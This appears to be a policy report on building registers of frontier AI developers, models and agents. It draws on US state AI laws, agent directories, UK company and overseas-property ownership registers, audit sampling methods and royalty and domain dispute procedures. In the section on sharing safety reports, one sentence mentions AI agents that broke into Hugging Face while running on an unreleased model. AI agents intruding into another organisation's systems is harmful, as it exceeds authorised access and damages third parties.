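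Linking registers improves coverage only if they have different gaps. Suppose there are 100 frontier developers in the world and each of three registers lists 70 of them. Together the registers list about 97 if their gaps are unrelated (1 − 0.3³ = 0.973), but only 70 if they all miss the same 30. AI registers probably share many gaps, because a lab with no customers or office in any of the jurisdictions that keep them has little reason to file with anyone. Officials also need the links to count developers. Without a common code for each developer, they would have 210 entries and couldn't tell whether these stood for 70 developers or 97.

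### What each government collects about AI

The existing AI laws do not even collect the same kind of record.

| Place | What the government receives | What a record is about |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Ownership and contact details, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | A company or an incident |
| California | Incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use | A company or an incident |
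| Illinois | Ownership details, incident reports | A company or an incident |
| EU | Entries for high-risk systems, notices about the largest models | A system or a model |
| China | Security assessments and descriptions of algorithms | A service |

The newest of the three state laws, Illinois's SB 315, takes effect on 1 January 2027, though developers have until 2028 to publish a safety framework and undergo independent audits, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. Like New York, Illinois bars large developers from operating a frontier model without a disclosure statement on file. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says developers must renew the statement every year, whereas New York requires renewal every two years. One state's register could therefore list a developer's current owners while the other still lists last year's.

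California does not require a disclosure statement, but developers submit incident reports and risk summaries through a confidential portal run by the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the office's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. New York receives almost the same two documents. A company operating in both states may send each a risk summary every three months, but neither law requires a number on the summaries that would show they are copies.

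The same incident could also appear in all three states' records. Suppose New York reports 12 incidents for a year, California 15 and Illinois 11. The true total could be anything from 15, if California's list includes every incident on the other two, to 38, if no incident appears twice. Outsiders could not work out the total from New York's yearly report, because *Section 1422 Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) requires the state to anonymise and combine the incident information it publishes.

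The states could fix this with little effort. The first state to receive an incident report would assign it a number, and the developer would put that number on every later report of the same incident. To identify companies, the states could ask for each company's legal entity identifier.

Connecting the states' records with those of the EU and China is harder. A company code would link a New York statement to the same developer's EU notice, but it would not show which Chinese service runs on which model. For that, every form would need a field for a permanent model code. The US and China are very unlikely to fund a central register together or to send each other confidential filings, but both could accept a code that reveals only that two records concern the same model.

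Congress could still create a central register for the United States. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that all three states can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of some of their own requirements. In California and New York this applies only to incident reports, while in Illinois it also applies to safety frameworks and audits. These provisions don't cover ownership statements, so developers would have to keep filing those with New York and Illinois. A developer that takes the federal route must send New York a copy of each incident report when it files with the federal authorities, so New York's records would not have a gap.

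### Sharing reports through a financial platform

Until there is a federal rule, the states need another way to share what they receive. In the *Lawfare* article *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that they use an existing platform for financial regulation as a secure channel for confidential safety reports. Narayan starts with the models that developers run internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards than their public products. Most of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running on an unreleased research model.

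Section 1422 already lets New York's AI office pass incident reports and internal-risk summaries to other government bodies at its discretion, after considering matters such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, so a financial platform would be convenient.

One such platform is the Nationwide Multistate Licensing System (NMLS), which states use to license mortgage lenders and money transmitters. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents financial regulators from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, owns and operates the system on behalf of state regulators, according to its *2025 Annual Report*. Under New York Codes, Rules and Regulations' *Nationwide Multistate Licensing System and Registry (NMLS)*, the head of the state's department may accept almost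 any filing through the system, provided the company agrees to the system's requirements and pays its fees. Similar fees would fund a shared AI registry without a new budget.

The idea is attractive because the platform exists and most states have no AI office of their own. A regulator in Ohio could learn of a serious incident within days, even though Ohio has no frontier AI law. But several details could cause trouble:

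- California's reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which isn't a financial regulator. The platform would have to give accounts to agencies outside its usual membership.
- New York exempts the reports from its own public records law. A copy in Ohio would fall under Ohio's law, so New York should get a written promise of confidentiality before sending anything.
- New York must restrict reports on internal use to staff with authority to see them. Each additional state with access gives hackers another way in.

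To reduce the last two risks, the office could send every state a short alert with the company, the date and the type of incident, and send the full report only to states that ask for it and can protect it.

New York can choose whether to share a report, so other states can't count on receiving it. Sharing would also cover only what developers had already filed. More governments would learn about the same companies, which is useful in an emergency, but sharing would not add any company that New York had missed.

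### Directories of agents

Agents have even more separate lists than frontier developers do. Singh and colleagues describe five of the systems below. Several of these researchers work at Cisco, which started AGNTCY, or at MIT, where NANDA began, so they are not neutral about which system is best. The sixth, the Agent Name Service, is a 2025 proposal modelled on the system that turns website names into network addresses.

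| System | What it lists | How software finds an entry |
|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Servers that offer tools to AI applications | Copies the central list |
| A2A agent cards | An agent's skills and the ways to log in to it | Reads a file at a standard address on the agent's website |
| AGNTCY | Agents, by skill and field of work | Searches a directory spread over many computers |
| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The agents inside one organisation | Looks in that organisation's own directory |
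| NANDA index | Agents, with signed statements about them | Follows the index to the statements |
| Agent Name Service | Agents, by a structured name | Looks up the name and checks a certificate |

A2A (Agent2Agent) is a standard that lets agents from different companies give each other tasks. Its cards are the simplest to publish, since a company only has to put a file on its own website. But to find a card, software has to know the website already or use a directory that somebody has compiled from the cards. A company uses Entra to decide which of its agents may open which files, so outsiders have no reason to see the entries.

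AGNTCY has the clearest links to the others. It can convert MCP and A2A records into its own format. It identifies each record by a digest, a hash of the record's contents. Two directories that hold identical records therefore compute the same digest independently, and software can fetch the record from whichever directory is closer.

Like any hash, the digest matches only exact copies. If a company describes the same agent slightly differently in two directories, the agent has two digests. The Agent Name Service has a related weakness, because its names include the communication standard and the version number. An agent that supports two standards would have two names, and an update would change both.

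NANDA's developers have shown it working with MCP, A2A and ordinary web connections inside companies. Agents can therefore communicate across these standards, but this does not give them a common register entry.

Suppose a hotel chain runs a single booking agent. The agent's reservation tool is in the MCP Registry, its agent card is on the hotel's website, AGNTCY has a record converted from the card, and the hotel's IT department has entered the agent in Entra. A researcher who could see all four entries might count four agents. A guest whom the agent has charged twice might find the card, but it is meant to give other software connection details, not to identify someone who will answer a complaint.

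Current listing totals are not enough to work out what share of agents each of these systems covers. The MCP Registry listed close to 2,000 servers in November 2025, two months after its launch, but a company can run a server without listing it. Nobody keeps a complete list of A2A cards, because owners host them on their own websites.

A government could use these systems without merging them. An official register could issue a permanent code for each operator or agent product, and the law could require the code in every public listing. MCP and A2A records are structured text files, so the hotel would add one line to each. A search program could then collect the public listings, group them by code and send any without a code to an official. The program couldn't find agents that appear only in a company's private directory, so the law would have to require the company to report them.

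## Finding missing and false entries

A search program can find public listings that lack a registration code, but not a model or agent that nobody has listed. The registry's own count doesn't show how many entries are missing, because forty entries could be every model the law covers or a tenth of them. To estimate its coverage, a registry needs a list that someone else compiled. It also has to check whether its existing entries are true.

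### Estimating a total nobody knows

Biologists who want to know how many fish live in a lake catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch. If half of that batch carries marks, they had probably marked about half the fish in the lake. The same method works with two lists:

estimated population = (entries on list one × entries on list two) ÷ entries on both

Suppose a registry holds 40 models. Researchers who have not seen it search company announcements, app stores and model-sharing sites, and find 50 models that the law covers. If 25 models are on both lists, the estimated total is 40 × 50 ÷ 25 = 80 models, so the registry holds about half of the models it should. The two lists together contain 65 different models (40 + 50 − 25), which leaves about 15 on neither list.

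With a second list this short, the result is rough. By chance alone, true coverage could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

The formula also assumes that a registered model is no more likely than an unregistered one to appear on the second list. This is often false, because a well-known model is more likely to be registered and easier for researchers to find. The next example has 100 models, of which 40 are well known.

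| | Exist | Registered | On the second list | On both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known models | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 |
| Obscure models | 60 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| All models | 100 | 51 | 38 | 29 |

For the bottom row, the formula gives 51 × 38 ÷ 29, or about 67 models, which implies coverage of 76%. True coverage is 51%. A second list drawn from complaints could instead lead the formula to underestimate coverage, if developers who avoid registering also cause more trouble.

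Researchers can reduce the bias by using the formula on each group separately. Here that gives 36 × 30 ÷ 27 = 40 well-known models and 15 × 8 ÷ 2 = 60 obscure ones, which are the correct numbers. But the second estimate is sensitive to chance, because only two of the obscure models the researchers found were in the registry. If three had been, the estimate would have been 40 instead of 60.

Two other problems are common. First, researchers may fail to recognise the same model under two names. If they missed 5 of the 25 matches in the first example, the estimate would rise to 100 and coverage would seem to be 40%. Second, a model that its developer keeps internal cannot appear on a list made from public sources, so the formula leaves it out. Finding those models requires a different kind of list, such as cloud and chip records.

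### Checking foreign property owners against land records

Sometimes the second list covers nearly the whole population, so the formula isn't needed. This was true of Britain's Register of Overseas Entities, which Parliament created in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, to show who owns British property through foreign companies. In England and Wales, foreign companies holding land acquired since 1999 had until 31 January 2023 to name their beneficial owners to Companies House, the company registrar. As in the American register, a beneficial owner is anyone with a large enough stake (here, more than 25%) or significant control.

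By law, an unregistered company faces restrictions on selling, leasing or mortgaging its land, according to Companies House's *Register of Overseas Entities approach to enforcement*.

*Catch me if you can* (Advani, Poux and colleagues, 2023) compared the register with the Land Registry's list of property titles owned by foreign companies. The lists shared no identifier, so the researchers had to match them by company name. They could not find 5,500 of the owners on the register.

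Some of these owners had done nothing wrong. About 300 had acquired their land before 1999 and were exempt. Up to 800 had sold it, though the Land Registry might still have listed them. Others had registered under a slightly different spelling. To estimate how many, the researchers searched by hand for a random sample of 100 unmatched owners. They found 13, which suggests about 700 missed matches overall and at most about 1,100.

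After the largest plausible deductions, at least 3,400 companies, or 12% of the foreign companies that owned property, had broken the law by not registering. After the smallest deductions, the number was 4,900, or 17%. An afternoon or two of searching by hand turned an unreliable count into a usable range, so anyone who audits an AI register by matching names should search by hand too.

In the same month, Companies House's *The Register of Overseas Entities* (2023) reported a compliance rate of around 90%. The study's figures imply a rate of 83–88%, so the official rate was only slightly too high. Yet essential information about the owners was missing or not public for 71% of the 152,000 properties.

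| Route | Properties affected | What the public could not see |
|---|---|---|
| The company had not registered | 9,000–13,000 | Any owner |
| It declared no beneficial owner | 11,000 | Who holds the shares |
| It declared only people with control | 7,300 | Who benefits |
| A trust was involved | 69,000 | Whom the trust benefits |
| A partnership was involved | 2,400 | Possibly some of the partners |
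| It named another company as an owner | 69,000 | Often, the people behind that company |

A property can be in several rows, so the numbers cannot be added to get a total. Most of these gaps came from the law. In a trust, a trustee manages property for somebody else's benefit. If the foreign company was the trustee, the law required it to name its own owners, which does not show who benefits from the property. Advani and colleagues consider such an entry worse than a blank one, because a reader who finds a name has no reason to keep looking.

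The government disagreed with this test. It said the register was meant to identify the owners of the foreign companies, who may not be the owners of the land, and that officials could see the trust details. Even by that standard, Advani and colleagues found that essential information was missing for about 31% of properties. LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* (2023) gives a slightly higher figure, reporting that even law enforcement could not identify the true owners of 35% of properties.

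The same dispute could arise over an AI register. If a small subsidiary files as the provider of a model that its parent company trained, the entry may be legally correct but of little use to someone who wants to know who can fix the model. Before anyone measures whether entries are correct, the law should specify which of the two companies an entry has to name.

### A condition that secured the filing

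In October 2023, Parliament passed a reform that requires foreign companies to give Companies House the title numbers of their properties, so that officials can match its register to the Land Registry's without relying on names. The reform also covers trustees that had been able to leave themselves out. However, the plan was to keep the title numbers off the public register, even though the Land Registry already publishes them. Withholding them protects nobody and makes outside checks harder.

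Tax Policy Associates, a think tank, repeated the comparison in January 2026 in *Who secretly owns Britain?* and found that the real owners of 44% of nearly 100,000 properties were hidden. It counted properties and sorted entries differently from Advani and colleagues, so the fall from 71% to 44% does not measure progress. Its breakdown by date of purchase is more informative.

| Entry for the property | Bought up to 2022 | Bought in 2025 |
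|---|---|---|
| Company not registered | 9% | 1% |
| Company claims to have no beneficial owner | 9% | 19% |
| Company names only a foreign company | 5% | 4% |
| Company names only trustees | 22% | 12% |
| Real owner hidden, in total | 45% | 36% |

Linking registration to property sales clearly increased filing. A buyer's lawyer is likely to point out the duty to register, and a bank is likely to insist on registration before lending. Failure to register fell by about nine-tenths. But the share of properties with a hidden owner fell by only a fifth, because nobody involved in a sale has to confirm that the entry is true, and because twice as many companies now claimed to have no beneficial owner.

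Tax Policy Associates suspects that weak enforcement has emboldened people to make false statements. That is plausible, but some of the claims that nobody holds more than 25% are true. A property fund with hundreds of investors may have no holder that large, and if such funds made up more of the buyers in 2025, the share of buyers making this claim would have risen without anyone lying. Checking a random sample of a hundred claims would probably show whether false statements explain the rise.

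Companies House does not seem to have done such a check. In *Foreign Companies*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister McDougall (2026) states that Companies House found no cases of beneficial-ownership non-compliance by foreign companies in 2025 and therefore issued no penalties for it. The minister adds that a company unable to identify its owners may give details of its managers instead. A company could therefore hide its owners by claiming it cannot identify them, and an authority that accepts the claim unchecked would record no violation.

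Enforcement has been weak too. According to Tax Policy Associates, in the first two years the government collected only 14 of the 444 fines it issued for breaking the register's rules. Companies House's *How the Register of Overseas Entities helps to tackle economic crime* (2026) nevertheless calls the link to property sales a "preventative barrier", and the link does prevent people from buying property without filing.

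A registration condition for AI would probably have the same effect. If cloud companies refused to sell unregistered models, nearly every model they sold would soon have an entry, but more of the entries might say "exempt" or "no parent model". The registry should plan from the start to check those answers.

The second list also had errors. Tax Policy Associates found foreign companies that the Land Registry had put on its list of British ones, and a £12 million house in Oxfordshire whose Panamanian owner was on neither list. Another misspelling led the program to count The Pokémon Company as unregistered, because the land records list it as "Pokermon".

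### Errors in the register of company controllers

Britain has a separate register for its own companies. Since 2016, nearly every UK company has had to name its "people with significant control", using much the same test as for foreign companies. Anyone can download the whole register for free.

In 2018 the anti-corruption group Global Witness and a team of volunteer data scientists ran programs over more than 10 million company records. Companies House said at the time that about 1.5% of active companies were not complying, but it was mainly counting companies that had filed nothing. The volunteers looked at what the others had filed:

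- More than 335,000 companies said they had no controller, which is legal if nobody passes the 25% test.
- More than 10,000 named a foreign company that probably did not qualify.
- 328 belonged to loops of companies that appeared to control themselves.
- 345 had a controller whom a court or the authorities had banned from being a company director.
- One controller had not been born yet.

A simple rule in the online form can stop an impossible birth date, and Companies House later added one. Adding up the owners' votes would be enough to reject a filing where they total more than 100%. Finding a loop requires comparing many entries, and finding a banned director requires checking another government list. None of these checks can detect a false name that looks ordinary.

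The problem of foreign companies persisted. Tax Policy Associates' *50,000 UK companies are unlawfully hiding their true owners* (2025) found about 50,000 cases. That is about five times the 2018 count, but the difference doesn't show how much the problem grew, because the two counts used different methods and the later one included dissolved companies. The think tank also warns that its program made mistakes.

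Many of the companies were probably confused rather than dishonest. A company secretary who commented on the analysis had corrected this error in filings by large law firms, and said the official website accepted a foreign company without flagging an error. A 2017 pilot supports this reading. Open Ownership's *Learning the lessons from the UK’s public beneficial ownership register* reports that Companies House identified 4,500 companies that had named a company in a tax haven. Companies House wrote to about 250 of them, and roughly 70% corrected their entries.

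Letters are among the cheapest forms of enforcement. At the pilot's rate, writing to all 4,500 companies would have produced about 3,150 corrections and left investigators a list of 1,350 companies, most of which could no longer claim ignorance. But nobody checked whether the corrected entries were true, so the pilot shows only that companies will replace an obviously wrong answer with an acceptable one.

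### Compulsory identity checks

For most of its history, Companies House had to accept almost anything a company sent in. It gained the power to question and reject filings in March 2024 and has been cleaning up the register since. *Cleaning House*, a summary of the government's latest progress report by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, says the registrar has removed 151,000 misused office addresses and 95,200 controllers' addresses.

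Since 18 November 2025, directors and controllers have also had to prove their identity through a government website or an authorised firm such as an accountant. A new company cannot form until its directors have done so. Existing directors had to do it by the date of their company's next annual statement, which spread the work over 12 months.

A year later, Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reported that around 90% of live companies had complied. People had verified their identities for more than 12 million appointments, with a person who holds three directorships counted three times. Salvador's *Companies House starts targeted enforcement as identity checks reach 12 million appointments* (2026) puts compliance more exactly at 88.1% of companies on 11 November, with another 11.4% on a path to compliance or enforcement.

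At the end of June, 55% of directors had told Companies House of their verified identity, but only 42% of controllers, the people the register exists to reveal, had done so (Geary 2026, *Millions of directors still unverified*). The November figure counts companies, so it does not show whether the controllers caught up.

As a useful side effect, the checks led to more than 75,000 corrections of personal details and uncovered 14,000 inaccurate addresses for controllers. These figures suggest that many small errors had built up unnoticed.

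The check proves that a named person exists and agreed to take part, which stops a fraudster from inventing a director or using a stranger's name. It does not prove that the person controls the company, so a hidden owner can still pay somebody with a valid passport to stand in. Advani and colleagues cite a similar finding that the professionals who verify foreign companies' entries were effective at checking people's identities but not their status.

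The Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026) announced the first prosecutions in September. Companies House also plans to put a note on the public record of anyone who missed the deadline to verify their identity. An AI register that issues numbers before checking the details could mark each entry "verified" or "not yet verified" from its first day, so that buyers would not mistake an unchecked entry for a checked one.

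### Reports from banks and advisers

Some businesses see documents that a registrar never gets. When a bank opens an account for a company, it asks who owns the company, and the answer may differ from the register. Since January 2020, British banks, accountants, law firms and others covered by money-laundering rules have had to report these discrepancies.

Norton Rose Fulbright's *Essential Corporate News* (2020) describes the procedure. The firm must report as soon as reasonably possible and may not save reports up to send in bulk. Companies House investigates and, if the report is right, asks the company to correct its entry. Companies House then tells the firm the outcome but does not tell the company that anyone reported it.

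This secrecy matters because the firm is reporting its own customer. Even so, an accountant has little to gain from a report and could lose a client over it. ICAEW is a professional body that supervises many British accountants, and its *Reporting discrepancies in the PSC register* says some firms had not reported material discrepancies. The method also fails if the firm copies the owner's name from the register, since the two records will then always agree.

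For AI, the firms with useful documents would include cloud companies, insurers, auditors and the outside laboratories that test models for dangerous abilities. A laboratory might receive build 5 of a model for testing when the register stops at build 2. Or an insurer might learn from an application that a company's agents make payments, although the register describes them as calendar assistants.

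The laboratory's identity would be harder to keep secret, because a developer that has hired only one laboratory will know who reported it. One solution is to require the laboratory to tell the developer first and to report the difference to the registry only if the entry is still wrong after 14 days. Reporting would then look like a routine duty, and developers would fix most honest mistakes before an official saw them. A laboratory that suspects a deliberate falsehood should be able to go straight to the registry, and the law should bar the developer from ending the contract in response.

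### Who may look at the register

Global Witness could find ownership loops and controllers who had not yet been born only because it could download every record. Its report compares the use of open and closed data. After Companies House stopped charging for company information in 2015, access went from about 6 million paid requests a year to more than 2 billion searches. Under a closed arrangement between Britain and its overseas territories, governments had shared ownership information with law enforcement just over 70 times in about two years. The 2 billion searches indicate how many chances people had to notice an error, but not how many errors they found, because most of the searches were surely routine checks on customers and suppliers.

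A 2018 EU directive required every member state to open its register of beneficial owners to any member of the public. A Luxembourg company and a business owner objected, and the EU's Court of Justice struck the requirement down on 22 November 2022. The court held that public access let an unlimited number of people learn about an owner's wealth and investments, and that owners could not defend themselves against misuse once others had copied the data. It found this a serious interference with privacy and data protection that went beyond what was strictly necessary to fight money laundering.

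Several countries, including Luxembourg and the Netherlands, closed their registers to the public within days of the ruling. The court had accepted that journalists and campaign groups working against money laundering have a legitimate interest in the data. Company Record's *The PSC Register at Ten* notes that access has since generally depended on showing such an interest. Under a 2024 directive, journalists, academics and civil-society groups whose work concerns money laundering qualify because of their occupation and do not have to justify each search. Member states had until 10 July 2026 to put this into their laws.

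Britain had left the EU, so its register of controllers stayed open. Britain compromised on trusts that own property through foreign companies. Since 31 August 2025, members of the public have been able to apply for details of these trusts. Howard Kennedy's *The Register of Overseas Entities* explains that applicants must name the trust, but must show a legitimate interest only when they ask about several trusts at once or in some sensitive cases.

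People who want to know who is behind a property rarely know the name of the trust, so this rule denied most of them access. The government dropped it from 9 July 2026, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Register of Overseas Entities* (2026). Before the same reform, a trust with one child among its beneficiaries could keep all of its details private. The registrar can now withhold the child's data and release the rest.

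The EU ruling protects individuals, so it has little bearing on a public list of AI developers and models. It would matter for a list of individuals who run agents, or of the people who own 5% of a private lab. For most AI records, the reasons for secrecy are different. A competitor could use a model's size, training data and compute to work out how the developer built it. Details of where the weights are stored and how the company guards them could help a thief.

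| Design | Who can spot an error | Main risk | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone, including competitors, customers and former staff | Developers give vague answers to protect secrets, or resist the law | Names, codes, dates and status |
| Restricted | Officials and perhaps approved researchers | Few people look, and false entries survive for years | Security measures and unreleased models |
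| Split | Anyone for the public fields, officials for the rest | Registrants move awkward facts into the closed part | A register that needs both |

A register split into public and closed parts seems best for AI, provided that the law decides which part each field goes in. If developers could choose, they would fill the closed part with whatever they least wanted people to see. Advani and colleagues point out that the owners who keep their names off the public register are not a random group, so conclusions drawn from the published part can be badly wrong.

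The public part should include the developer, the model's name and permanent code, its builds and their hashes, its parent model, and the dates of release and withdrawal. Publishing the hashes reveals nothing about the weights. The registry can keep exact compute confidential and publish a band, such as 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP, much as the UK register shows shareholdings in bands of 25–50%, 50–75% and above. An unreleased model could appear as only a code and its developer's name, so that outsiders could at least count it.

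Researchers also need to download the public part in full. If they can look up only one model at a time, they can check a suspicion they already have, but they can't search for duplicates, loops or impossible values. For the closed fields, a registry could approve a few outside researchers, who would work on the registry's computers and publish only totals.

### How complete governments' lists of their own AI are

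Several governments list the AI that their own departments use. These lists have had large gaps, even though departments should be easy to cover. They are public bodies with no owners to hide, and official auditors can demand their files.

The best measurement of missing entries comes from the Netherlands, which opened a public algorithm register in December 2022. The Netherlands Court of Audit asked central government organisations what AI they were using or trying out. In October 2024 it reported that 70 organisations had named 433 systems, and that only 5%, about 22, were in the register. Registration was not yet compulsory, so the 5% reflects voluntary registration. The organisations also reported the 433 systems themselves, so some may have left the same system out of both the register and their answers to the audit.

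The Dutch register had grown to roughly 1,000 entries by 2025. Many came from municipalities, and many describe ordinary algorithms, such as a formula for calculating a benefit. The total therefore can't show how far central government has closed the gap for AI. Measuring that would take a second survey like the first.

Since 2024, central government departments in Britain have had to publish records of algorithmic tools that deal directly with the public or have a significant influence on decisions. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records. A National Audit Office survey in autumn 2023 had found AI already in use at 32 of 87 public bodies, and most of the others were testing or planning it. Some of that AI may not have needed a record, so these numbers don't give the exact share of tools that were registered. But 33 records was very low for the whole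 of central government, and the committee criticised the slow progress.

US federal agencies, except the military and the intelligence agencies, must publish an inventory of their AI every year. They listed more than 2,000 uses for 2024. At 11 agencies GAO examined in a July 2025 report, the number rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024. Part of the increase was new AI and part may have been better reporting, but it is impossible to tell from the inventories alone how much was due to each.

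In December 2023, GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies. A later audit of the Department of Homeland Security shows why someone has to ask agencies about their entries. The department's inventory listed two uses of AI for cybersecurity, but when GAO's auditors asked about them, officials said that one was not AI.

Half of the entries in that category were therefore false, even though the department had no reason to lie. An AI register that covers private companies will have false entries from the same honest confusion, and some deliberate falsehoods as well. The Dutch and American auditors also relied on their right to get answers from every organisation on the list, and a new AI office may lack that right.

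### An audit plan for an AI register

An auditor needs a sample of the register's entries to estimate how many are correct and current. This sample can't reveal models or agents that have no entry, so the auditor also needs a sample from a second list to check against the register and estimate how many are missing.

| What the register lists | Useful second lists | What they would still miss |
|---|---|---|
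| Developers | Cloud and chip records, investment announcements, other governments' registers | Labs with their own data centres abroad |
| Models | Model-sharing sites, cloud companies' catalogues, app stores, published test results, government contracts | Models used only inside a company |
| Training runs | Cloud bills and compute ledgers | Runs on a developer's own machines, unless it keeps an honest ledger |
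| Agents and operators | Hosting companies' customer lists, banks' records of payments by agents, complaints | Agents on home computers that make no payments |

At least one of the lists should not depend on how well known a model is. Published test results mostly cover well-known models, whereas cloud billing records also include customers nobody has written about. The auditor should compile the second list without looking at the register, remove models that the law does not cover, and then match the two by code or hash where possible. Where only names are available, somebody should search by hand for a random 100 of the unmatched entries, as Advani and colleagues did.

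**How many entries to check.** To measure the share of correct entries to within about 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs a random sample of roughly 385 from a very large register. A small register needs fewer:

sample = 385 ÷ (1 + 384 ÷ number of entries)

For 300 models, this gives 169 to check. For 100,000 operators it gives 383, so a register over 300 times as large needs only a little more than twice the work. If a register has fewer than about 100 entries, as a register of frontier developers would, the auditor should check them all.

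**What to verify.** For each model in the sample, the auditor would:

- call the emergency contact and see whether a person with authority answers;
- compare the registered hash with the file that the developer or a cloud company is running;
- compare the declared compute with the bill or ledger;
- confirm the owner and the parent model from contracts or company records;
- look for changes since the last filing, such as a new build or a sale.

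If this takes two hours per model, 169 models would take 338 hours, or about nine weeks of one person's time. Even an office as small as New York's could spare that time.

Advani and colleagues recommend both random and targeted checks, following the approach of the British tax authority. Targeted checks find more errors for the same effort. The obvious targets are answers that spare a registrant further work, such as "exempt", "no parent model" or a compute figure just below a threshold. In the UK registers, the corresponding answer was "no beneficial owner". But the error rate among suspicious entries can't be used to estimate the rate among the rest, so the auditor has to report the results of random and targeted checks separately. The registry should also keep funding random checks in years when they find few errors, because otherwise it won't know whether the targeting still works.

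Software can compare the register with public lists every month and send each contact a test message every quarter. The random audit should take place once a year, and an outside body should draw the sample because the registry has an interest in good results. Cloud records are worth comparing with the register each time a developer gives notice of a large training run.

Multiplying the share of models that have filed by the share of entries that are correct and current gives the register's coverage of what the law applies to. Suppose 48 of the 60 models on the second list are in the register, and 135 of the 169 sampled entries are correct and current. Both shares are about 80%, so coverage is about 64%. With only 60 models on the second list, the filing rate could be wrong by 10 points either way, so an increase from 80% to 83% the following year would not show that filing had improved.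 Finding dangerous systems that the law leaves out, the other source of lost coverage, requires a separate search among models below the threshold.

Agents need a different kind of sample, because most instances stop running before an auditor could inspect them. The auditor could pick 400 recent actions at random, such as payments that banks have recorded as coming from an agent, and try to trace each one to the right operator and get an answer. If this succeeds for 300 payments, the register works for about 75% of such payments. The auditor should sample ordinary payments rather than disputed ones, because operators that customers complain about are probably harder to find.

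## Settling disputes over entries

When an auditor traces a payment to an agent's operator, the operator may deny that the agent is theirs. An AI register will have to deal with many disagreements like this one. Most will be of five kinds:

| Question in dispute | Example | Closest existing procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Must this be registered? | A developer argues that its model is too weak to count as a systemic risk | EU AI Act |
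| Who is responsible for it? | Two companies each name the other as provider of a fine-tuned model | Music royalties |
| Are two entries the same model? | A developer accuses a rival of registering a copy of its model as new | No official one |
| Who may use this name? | A stranger registers an agent called "Heron Support" | Internet domains |
| Is this entry false? | A fraudster registers agents at a bakery's address | Company registers |

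### Claims that add up to more than 100%

Several people may claim shares of the same song that add up to more than 100%. Under its *Dispute Policy* (2021), the Mechanical Licensing Collective gives the claimants time to produce documents, then holds the royalties until they agree or a court rules, without deciding who is right itself.

Suppose Ana registered 60% of a song in January and Ben registered the other 40%. In September, Carla claims 25%, which brings the total to 125%.

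1. Carla can't add her share online, because the song has been in the database for more than 90 days. According to The MLC's *What is an overclaim and how do I resolve one*, she has to contact the support team.
2. The Collective gives Carla 30 days to send a signed contract or, if she has none, a notarised declaration explaining why. It keeps paying Ana and Ben, and doesn't yet have to tell them.
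3. If Carla sends a document, the Collective stops paying out the disputed royalties. It tells Ana and Ben, gives all three each other's contact details, and allows Ana and Ben 30 days to send documents of their own.
4. The Collective adds up the documented claims. If Ana and Ben both reply, the total is still 125%, and it holds the money until all three agree in writing or a court decides.

If Ben misses the email, the documented claims total only 85%. The Collective then accepts Ana's and Carla's claims and releases their money. It may reject Ben's claim, but he can refile it later with evidence. If all the claims are less than 90 days old, the Collective notifies everyone at once and holds the money from the start.

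These rules favour whoever registered first, as do those of SoundExchange, which collects royalties for recordings. According to its *Understanding My Catalog*, a new claimant who doesn't respond within 30 days automatically loses to the existing one. This protects owners from strangers who claim shares of thousands of songs in the hope that some owners won't notice.

The Collective doesn't check whether the documents are genuine or support the claim, and it sets no deadline for ending a dispute. A weak claim backed by a signed paper can therefore hold up royalties for years, and the claimant can demand payment to withdraw it. The Collective can limit the harm by holding only the disputed share. Only a tiny part of its royalties is on hold.

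AI registers will often have the opposite problem. Songwriters compete for shares because they get paid for them, but companies will try to avoid being named as the provider of a model that has caused harm, so the model may go unclaimed. Withholding money until the companies agree would not help, because they aren't owed any. The law needs to name a default provider, which has to answer questions until somebody proves that another company should.

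### Who may use a name

An internet domain can have only one holder, so companies often fight over them. Anyone who registers a .com address agrees to the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP), which lets a trademark owner claim the address without going to court. The owner has to prove all of the following:

- the domain is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark;
- the holder has no right to the name or legitimate interest in it;
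- the holder registered the domain and is using it in bad faith, for example to sell it to the trademark owner at a profit.

The complainant chooses one of five approved organisations to hear the case. The busiest is the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency. Its standard fee for up to five domains has long been $1,500 with one panellist and $4,000 with three. The complainant pays the whole fee, but the two sides split it if only the holder wants three panellists.

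While the case is open, the company that manages the domain prevents the holder from transferring it, but the website stays online. The holder has 20 days to respond. A panellist normally decides within 14 days of being appointed, and the whole case takes about two months. The panellist can cancel the domain or transfer it to the complainant, but can't award damages. A holder who loses can stop the transfer by starting a lawsuit within ten business days.

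WIPO handled 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, slightly more than in any earlier year. Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026) reports that panellists denied 5% and that 15% settled before a decision. The other 80% ended in a transfer or cancellation, so complainants won about 94% of the cases that reached a decision (80 ÷ 85). WIPO's 2024 figures are almost the same, with 79% transferred, 1% cancelled and 4% denied.

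Complainants can win this often without biased panellists, because trademark owners have little reason to spend $1,500 on a weak case and many domain holders never respond. But letting complainants choose which organisation hears the case gives these organisations a reason to please them. GigaLaw's *Domain Name Disputes Rise and Fall in 2025* puts the share of decisions made outside WIPO at about 44%, so complainants have a real choice. An AI registry should assign panellists itself to avoid creating this incentive.

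An AI register should also have fewer disputes about names, because only its permanent codes have to be unique. Two honest companies can both call a model "Orion". The registry would need the three-part test only when somebody picks a name to mislead people. If the complainant wins, the registry should remove the name from the entry but keep the code. Transferring the entry to the complainant, as happens with domains, would make them responsible for a fraudster's agent.

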